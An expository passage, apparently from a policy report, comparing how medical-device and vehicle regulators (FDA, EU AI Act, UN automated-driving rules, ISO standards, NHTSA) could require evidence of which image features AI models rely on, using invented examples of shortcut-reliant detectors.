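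A hospital could therefore use a regulated model to find abnormalities and an unregulated program to write them up. If the model makes a mistake because it relies on a drain, and the radiologist accepts its finding, the program will treat the finding as fact.

To be exempt from device regulation, software must also let a health professional independently review the basis of its recommendations. The 2026 guidance relaxed this requirement. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, a summary of the general approach is enough if it lets the user understand the basis of the recommendation. This is the US rule that comes closest to requiring an understandable reason, but it doesn't apply to image-analysis software, which can't qualify for the exemption. A summary of the general approach also wouldn't show which features a particular answer depended on.

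### A proposal for generative AI

Vision-language models that write radiology reports are harder to test because they accept open-ended questions and can answer the same question in different ways. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026 and asked for comments. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA's paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. It places no requirements on manufacturers, so they can't yet base their plans on it.

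Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes its main idea, which is to evaluate these devices somewhat as medical authorities evaluate clinicians. The evaluation would have two stages:

1. **Device benchmarking.** The manufacturer tests the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour, communication and ability to handle new situations, without involving patients.
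2. **Clinical confirmation.** It shows that the device works in real or realistic clinical conditions. Depending on the risk, this could mean testing on old patient records, running the device in the background without using its answers, or holding a randomised trial.

The comparison with clinicians has a weakness for medical images. An examiner can reasonably assume that a trainee who correctly reads a hundred X-rays has looked at them, but that assumption isn't safe for a model. *The Illusion of Readiness* found that leading models often answered medical image questions correctly even with the image removed.

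The benchmarking stage would therefore be more informative if it included controls that exams for humans don't need, such as repeating the questions without images. These controls would cost little compared with a clinical study.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the original benchmark from time to time, or have clinicians review a sample of the answers given in real use. Repeating the benchmark could detect a change in the underlying model, but it would miss a shortcut that worked on the original questions. Clinicians reviewing real cases would be more likely to find the shortcut, especially if their sample included types of patients who were rare in the benchmark.

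Many of these products use another company's foundation model, so the device manufacturer may know little about its training data. The paper suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily submit a confidential file to the FDA, and manufacturers could refer to that file in their own submissions. Reviewers could use the file to identify hospitals or image collections that might be sources of shortcuts, but only if the developer chooses to submit one.

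### What the EU's AI Act adds

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence that a device works as intended and to keep monitoring it after release. Most software that informs a diagnosis also needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale.

The AI Act, a separate EU law, treats AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's assessment. The duties for high-risk systems include three articles that bear on how users understand a model and how well it works:

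- **Article 13** covers transparency. Users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and foreseeable conditions that could affect its performance. Where applicable, they must also describe any technical ability to provide information that helps explain an output.
- **Article 14** covers human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it.
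- **Article 15** covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must perform consistently at an appropriate level and withstand errors and faults as far as possible.

None of these articles specifies a test of which features a model relies on. A manufacturer could provide a heat map under Article 13 without showing that it is faithful to the model. Article 14 would require the manufacturer to design for effective oversight, but the experiments with doctors suggest that explanations don't reliably let people catch a biased model. Article 15 could support a requirement that removing a drain from an image must not change the model's answer, because that is a reasonable test of robustness. Someone would still have to write that requirement and set a threshold.

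Two other parts of the Act may be more useful for finding shortcuts. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, which could reveal that most training images of collapsed lungs also show chest drains. The technical documentation must also describe "the relevance of the different parameters". This is the closest the Act comes to addressing which features a model relies on, but it doesn't specify how to verify the description. In a deep network, "parameters" could mean the millions of individual weights, and a radiologist would learn nothing from the relevance of each one.

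MDCG 2025-6, a guidance document from EU medical device and AI authorities, explains how to follow EU medical device law and the AI Act together. A manufacturer can use one set of documentation and quality procedures for both, and the notified body can check both sets of requirements in one assessment. The document is non-binding and doesn't add a test of which features a model relies on.

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply to these products, because the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, postponed them until 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety laws. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act's product list that already includes vehicles. Most of the high-risk duties don't apply directly to products in that part. A manufacturer should check where the current version of the Act lists medical devices before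 planning around Articles 13 to 15.

### The UK and international principles

The UK regulates medical software under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which have been amended but predate today's image models. In 2021, the UK's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published ten principles for good machine learning practice with the FDA and Health Canada.

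The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national authorities coordinate their approaches, issued its own ten principles in January 2025. They include keeping training and test data independent, testing under clinically relevant conditions, considering how people and the model perform together, and monitoring deployed models. The principles are non-binding and don't prescribe a method for finding out which features a model uses. They are useful because they encourage regulators to ask for similar evidence, so a manufacturer that runs a good test on outside data for one country may be able to reuse the results in another.

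### What the public can see

US manufacturers give the FDA much more information than they publish. For most authorised devices, the public gets a summary of the evidence behind the FDA's decision. The FDA recommends that summaries of AI devices include the type of model, its limitations, the source and size of the data, the demographics of the patients, the statistical uncertainty and any plans for updates. Manufacturers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. None of the recommended items covers which features the model relies on.

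The draft suggests putting the information on a model card, a short standard description of a model and its performance. The FDA says research has shown that model cards increase users' trust and understanding. More trust is useful only if the model is trustworthy. A model card would be more helpful for detecting shortcuts if it listed the suspected shortcuts, the tests for each one and the results, including the number of untreated patients.

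The FDA's example summary is fairly detailed but leaves out the most useful number. It describes a fictional model that detects "Disease X" from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The developer trained the model on data from 30,000 patients in two hospital networks, 20% of whom had the disease. The summary lists the patients' race, sex and age, four compatible types of ECG machine, and the model's sensitivity (87%) and specificity (83%).

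But the training description doesn't give the share of patients who had the disease in each hospital network or for each type of machine. If 35% of patients in one network had it and 5% in the other, with equal numbers of patients from each, the overall rate would still be 20%, and the model could improve its score by recognising the network, as in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. A small table of the number of sick and healthy patients for each hospital and machine would reveal this risk.

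## What do vehicle regulators and safety standards ask for?

Vehicle regulators and safety standards mostly require a manufacturer to find how its system could hurt someone and to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer generally decides whether its evidence should cover which image features a detector relies on. In many cases, an assessor can still ask for that evidence, because a safety argument about a pedestrian detector is hard to complete without it.

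### Four standards applied to one detector

Suppose a car's detector finds people on crosswalks from 40 metres away but people elsewhere from only 22 metres, because it relies partly on the stripes. Four published standards are relevant to this problem. All four are on the reading list of a UN working group on AI in vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes and summarises UN papers on vehicle rules. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

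**ISO 26262** deals with faults, which occur when hardware or software doesn't do what its design calls for. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. The rating determines how strict the development and testing must be. It would be a fault if a damaged memory cell changed the detector's weights and the detector stopped finding people. The detector's reliance on stripes isn't this kind of fault, because the network learned it while the chips and code worked as the engineers intended.

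ISO 26262 has no method for explaining a neural network, and some common software checks reveal little about one. One such check is code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that the tests have run. Ordinary software takes different branches for different inputs, so high coverage requires many tests. A neural network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph of an empty road could run almost all of its code.

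**ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Engineers look for weaknesses in the design and for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into a hazard. Here the weakness is the model's reliance on crosswalk stripes, and the triggering condition is a person crossing where there are none. The standard would also cover the way the Tempe vehicle repeatedly discarded a pedestrian's track.

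ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. A shortcut in the network that nobody has thought of creates unknown hazards, and one way to find them is to check which features the network relies on. The standard includes guidance on machine learning, but a team can follow the standard by testing many road scenarios without explaining how its network makes decisions.

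**ISO/PAS 8800:2024** extends the same concerns to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard is ready. It covers the life cycle of an AI component, from safety requirements and training data to the safety argument and monitoring on the road. Explainability is one property that can support the safety argument, but the specification doesn't prescribe an explanation method or a passing score. Of the four documents, it is the most natural basis for a requirement such as "removing the stripes must not delay detection by more than 0.2 seconds", although the manufacturer would have to write that requirement.

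**UL 4600** covers safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics the safety case has to address, including machine learning, and calls for an independent assessment. It doesn't set a passing score for driving performance. An assessor could ask why the developer believes the detector recognises people by their bodies, and the developer could answer with heat maps, pairs of scenes that differ only in the stripes, or something else. The assessor would need to know that a heat map is much weaker evidence than a pair of such scenes.

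### The two UN texts

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two texts on automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are switched on. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement based on type approval, under which an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Twelve members, including the US, China, the EU and Japan, voted for the GTR and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

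The two texts share their technical requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

The effective date of Regulation No. 185 is uncertain. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported on 13 July that the regulation would come into force in about a month. But the 1958 agreement gives countries six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation, which suggests a date in early 2027. A manufacturer should confirm the date with its approval authority.

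The GTR went onto the UN's global register on the day of the vote, but it doesn't bind any manufacturer until a country puts it into national law. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start that process for some or all of the text. A country that decides it can't adopt the GTR has to tell the forum why.

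### What the manufacturer has to show

When the forum discussed the drafts in March 2026, Japan's representative said that the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This approach allows evidence about which features a model relies on, but it does not require a standard test for shortcuts.

The safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks. UN News (2026) reports that it must cover the whole life of the driving system and pass an audit. For the invented detector, a good procedure might require engineers to list possible shortcuts before each release and test each one. An auditor could check that the procedure exists and that the engineers followed it, but they could have followed it without thinking of the stripes.

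The safety case is then a structured argument that the vehicle itself is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, stresses that the draft relies on this argument instead of a single performance threshold. The system is usually compared with a competent and careful human driver and has to be at least as safe, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

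Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, sent NHTSA comments on the draft. Collision Repair Mag quotes its director of safety advocacy, William Wallace, who wants clear, measurable criteria behind the comparison with a human driver. The concern is justified, because an average can hide a shortcut. Suppose human drivers notice 2% of pedestrians too late, wherever those people cross. The detector is late for 1% of people on crosswalks and 8% of people elsewhere, and nine out of ten people cross at crosswalks:

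0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%

The detector does better than the human drivers on average, but away from crosswalks it is late four times as often as they are. Comparing only the averages in a safety case would hide this.

A July 2026 proposal for the official guidance describes the human driver as a general concept and asks manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply it. An assessor could use this to ask for results by type of crossing. A competent driver can notice a person without crossing stripes, so a detector that needs them clearly falls short of that driver.

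### Testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads

Manufacturers must support the safety case with simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Simulation is the most useful of these for checking which features a model relies on, since engineers can change one feature and replay the scene. A June 2026 amendment, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, requires manufacturers to document what each simulation toolchain covers and identify its limitations. So if a carmaker used simulated scenes to argue that its detector doesn't rely on stripes, an assessor could ask whether the simulator reproduces worn paint, wet asphalt and glare.

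The rules also provide for confirmatory track tests, in which an assessor checks some of the manufacturer's claims. These tests can reveal a large effect but can't rule out a small one. If an assessor ran 20 independent pairs of tests, one with stripes and one without in each pair, and saw no important delay, the true rate of delays could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. The claim of a much lower rate would still depend on the simulated pairs.

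The regulations describe in some detail the situations a vehicle should handle. An annex lists animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026, the experts considered a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to add animals to the definition of other road users, and some asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. The annex's list helps an assessor decide what to put in front of the car. But unless the tests also vary the background, a vehicle could respond correctly to a deer in every listed scenario while relying on the forest behind it.

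Some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement, according to a UK paper of 30 September 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The paper raised the question of whether the assessment section should be aligned, simplified or removed. Until countries settle this, two authorities could reasonably demand different evidence for the same requirement.

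### Monitoring on the road

Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems. The European Commission has proposed indicators that could warn of danger before a crash. Its October 2026 paper tested two of them on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and estimated time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832.

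Indicators like these could show that a vehicle often gets dangerously close to people, but not that the crosswalk stripes are the reason. To find that out, the manufacturer would need to record whether each incident happened at a crosswalk, along with the lighting and other suspected cues. It would also need to know how often the vehicle meets people in each setting. If nine out of ten people it meets are on crosswalks, then ten incidents on crosswalks and ten elsewhere would mean that the rate of incidents per encounter is nine times higher away from crosswalks.

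### What the official guidance adds

The forum is preparing a guidance document to help authorities interpret both texts the same way. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a table puts explanations and examples beside the regulatory text, and the explanations don't create new duties. Experts worked through nearly 60 requested changes in the summer of 2026, and as of September, adoption was planned for March 2027.

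The summary of the version dated 13 November 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, lists topics such as safety management, test environments, the structure of safety cases and monitoring. It lists no separate topic for AI or for explaining a perception network. Useful provisions could still appear under the broader topics, particularly in the examples of acceptable evidence. A worked example of a paired-scene test for a pedestrian detector would give assessors a specific test to request.

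The 2025 drafting papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs include a guidance proposal on assessing AI datasets and an industry proposal to clarify a statement about the use of AI. Assessing a dataset could help expose a shortcut before training, for instance by counting how many of the pedestrians in the images are on crosswalks.

A separate UN working group is studying AI in vehicles more generally. According to the proposal to create it, in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, the group was needed because manufacturers were presenting vehicles with AI in safety-critical functions, and approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how companies developed that AI. An authority can require a manufacturer to submit a safety case, but the authority's staff still need to know what to ask about the network.

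In April 2026, the group produced a catalogue of risks covering specification, model design and training, data, testing, and monitoring in use. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the catalogue suggests current rules may need review for AI-specific testing. But the group's main reference document was unfinished in June 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* records a request for an extension until June 2027. At a meeting in January 2026, Canada's representative urged the experts to work with industry and not to assume that regulation was mature enough, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA*.

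### Japan's question about end-to-end driving

Japan presented a paper on end-to-end driving models at a meeting in Sydney from 6 to 9 October 2026. Japan acknowledged advantages such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps, but also listed three concerns: people can see little of how the model reaches decisions, its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

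The paper proposes that countries first identify the issues, then discuss them and consider requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and only then amend the rules. It therefore leaves open whether manufacturers should have to provide evidence about which features a model relies on. But of the two proposals made that month, Japan's gives more support for requiring such evidence, because it treats the inability to see why a model acted as a possible regulatory problem.

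An end-to-end model may not produce boxes around pedestrians, so an assessor might not be able to tell whether it failed to perceive a person or planned badly. The assessor could still learn what the planned path depended on by comparing paired scenes with the same speed history, even if nobody could describe the model's internal steps.

The same approach could help after a crash if the vehicle had saved enough data. Investigators could replay the moments before impact, first unchanged and then with one object removed at a time. If the unchanged replay gave a different decision from the one made on the road, either the recording would be incomplete or the software would vary between runs. The European Commission submitted a paper on data storage for end-to-end systems in March 2025, so regulators were already considering what such vehicles should record.

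### The Dutch proposal to audit the organisation

The Netherlands proposed a different approach in a presentation dated 22 October 2026, for a meeting of the AI group later that month. Companies would have an AI management system alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates, with procedures for data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. Regulators would assess those procedures instead of requiring product-specific AI tests or a new approval after each model update.

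Under this proposal, the manufacturer might produce evidence about features under its own procedures. The authority could check that the manufacturer investigates shortcuts, but it wouldn't necessarily examine whether the current detector relies on stripes.

There are good arguments for auditing the process. Researchers haven't agreed on a general test for reliance, and a fixed official test could become outdated or encourage companies to train for it. A company that updates its model often also needs a process that works every time. But a process audit can't replace results from the finished network, because a team could follow a sensible procedure, test ten suspected cues and miss an eleventh. Authorities that lack a frame of reference for auditing AI development would also need one before they could audit an AI management system well.

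The proposal is also in tension with another UN description of AI in regulated vehicle systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, under that document retraining produces a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must validate again and submit for a new assessment. This approach is safer against shortcuts because retraining can remove one and introduce another. A reasonable compromise would let manufacturers make minor updates without a new approval if they repeat a fixed set of outside-data and edit tests and give the authority the results.

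Neither proposal will change the rules soon. The next phase of work on the two UN texts began with a mandate for at least two rounds of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2028 as the target for intermediate drafts and January 2029 as the deadline for final ones.

### Emergency brakes in ordinary cars

The new UN texts don't cover a pedestrian detector that only triggers an emergency brake in a car with a human driver, the kind of system SMIRK simulates. Separate UN rules on emergency braking apply to those cars. These rules depend much more on fixed tests of whether a vehicle approaching a dummy under set conditions brakes in time.

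At a meeting in Tokyo in November 2026, experts agreed that night tests with pedestrians were a priority. They set September 2028 as the date for the new requirements to enter into force, followed by a transition of two to three years. Night tests would catch a detector that needs daylight to find people, but would be less likely to catch one that relies on a feature all the test dummies share, such as their clothing or movement. An authority could reduce that risk by changing the dummy's clothes and surroundings between runs without telling the manufacturer in advance.

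### The EU AI Act and vehicles

Most of the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act don't apply directly to vehicles, which the Act mostly leaves to the EU's vehicle laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new rules under those laws. A carmaker therefore can't assume that Article 13, on transparency, applies to its detector as it would to other high-risk products.

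The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets procedures and technical specifications for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. A future amendment could adapt the AI Act's requirements on data, transparency and robustness to vehicles. The Act's rules would need adapting because those on human oversight depend on a person who can interpret and override the output, and a driverless car may have no such person on board. For perception, the most useful addition would be a robustness requirement that the detector still find a visible person when the background changes in specified ways.

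### NHTSA's open docket

In the US, vehicles don't need NHTSA's approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. A shortcut in a detector could lead to a recall if it made the vehicle unreasonably dangerous, but by then the vehicle would already be on the road.

On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a docket for comments on new voluntary guidance for automated driving. The agency plans to publish drafts topic by topic and combine them later. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend the deadline. The possible chapters include safety cases, the vehicle's driving abilities, advanced testing methods and data monitoring. None of the listed chapter titles refers to explanations or to what a perception model relies on.

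The chapter on testing methods would be a good place to recommend paired scenes, and the chapter on safety cases could recommend that manufacturers list the shortcuts they considered. Manufacturers could decline to follow these recommendations, but the guidance would have more influence if buyers, insurers or courts came to expect the evidence it describes.

### What an assessor could demand today

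An assessor is in the strongest position when starting from the manufacturer's claim. If the manufacturer claims in its safety case that the detector finds people throughout its operational design domain, and that domain includes streets without crosswalks, the assessor can ask for evidence from those streets. The table applies this approach to the invented detector. The middle column lists reasonable requests under a safety-case approach, but an authority's powers depend on the law it applies.

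| Subject | What an assessor could reasonably request | What the manufacturer still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | An explanation of how the team searched for shortcuts | Which cues to list |
| Test results | Separate miss rates on and off crosswalks | How to collect the images and, usually, the acceptance threshold |
| Simulation | The toolchain's scope and limitations, and evidence that it matches real roads | The simulator and which features to vary |
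| Track tests | A check of selected claims, including one without stripes | The evidence that supports rarer cases |
| Updates | Proof that earlier tests still hold after retraining | How the network is designed and retrained |
| Monitoring | Reports of safety incidents and how the company investigates them | Whether to record suspected cues that no rule names |
| Explanations | Reasons to believe any explanation the safety case depends on | Heat maps, prototypes, concept scores or none of these |

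The assessor would have a weak basis for demanding a heat map, since the manufacturer could argue for the detector's safety without one. The manufacturer would find it harder to refuse to compare detection with and without stripes, because the result is direct evidence of whether the claim is true. If the manufacturer has no such comparison, a type-approval authority could refuse to accept the claim as written. The manufacturer would then have to run the test, find other convincing evidence, or limit the system to roads where its existing evidence applies.
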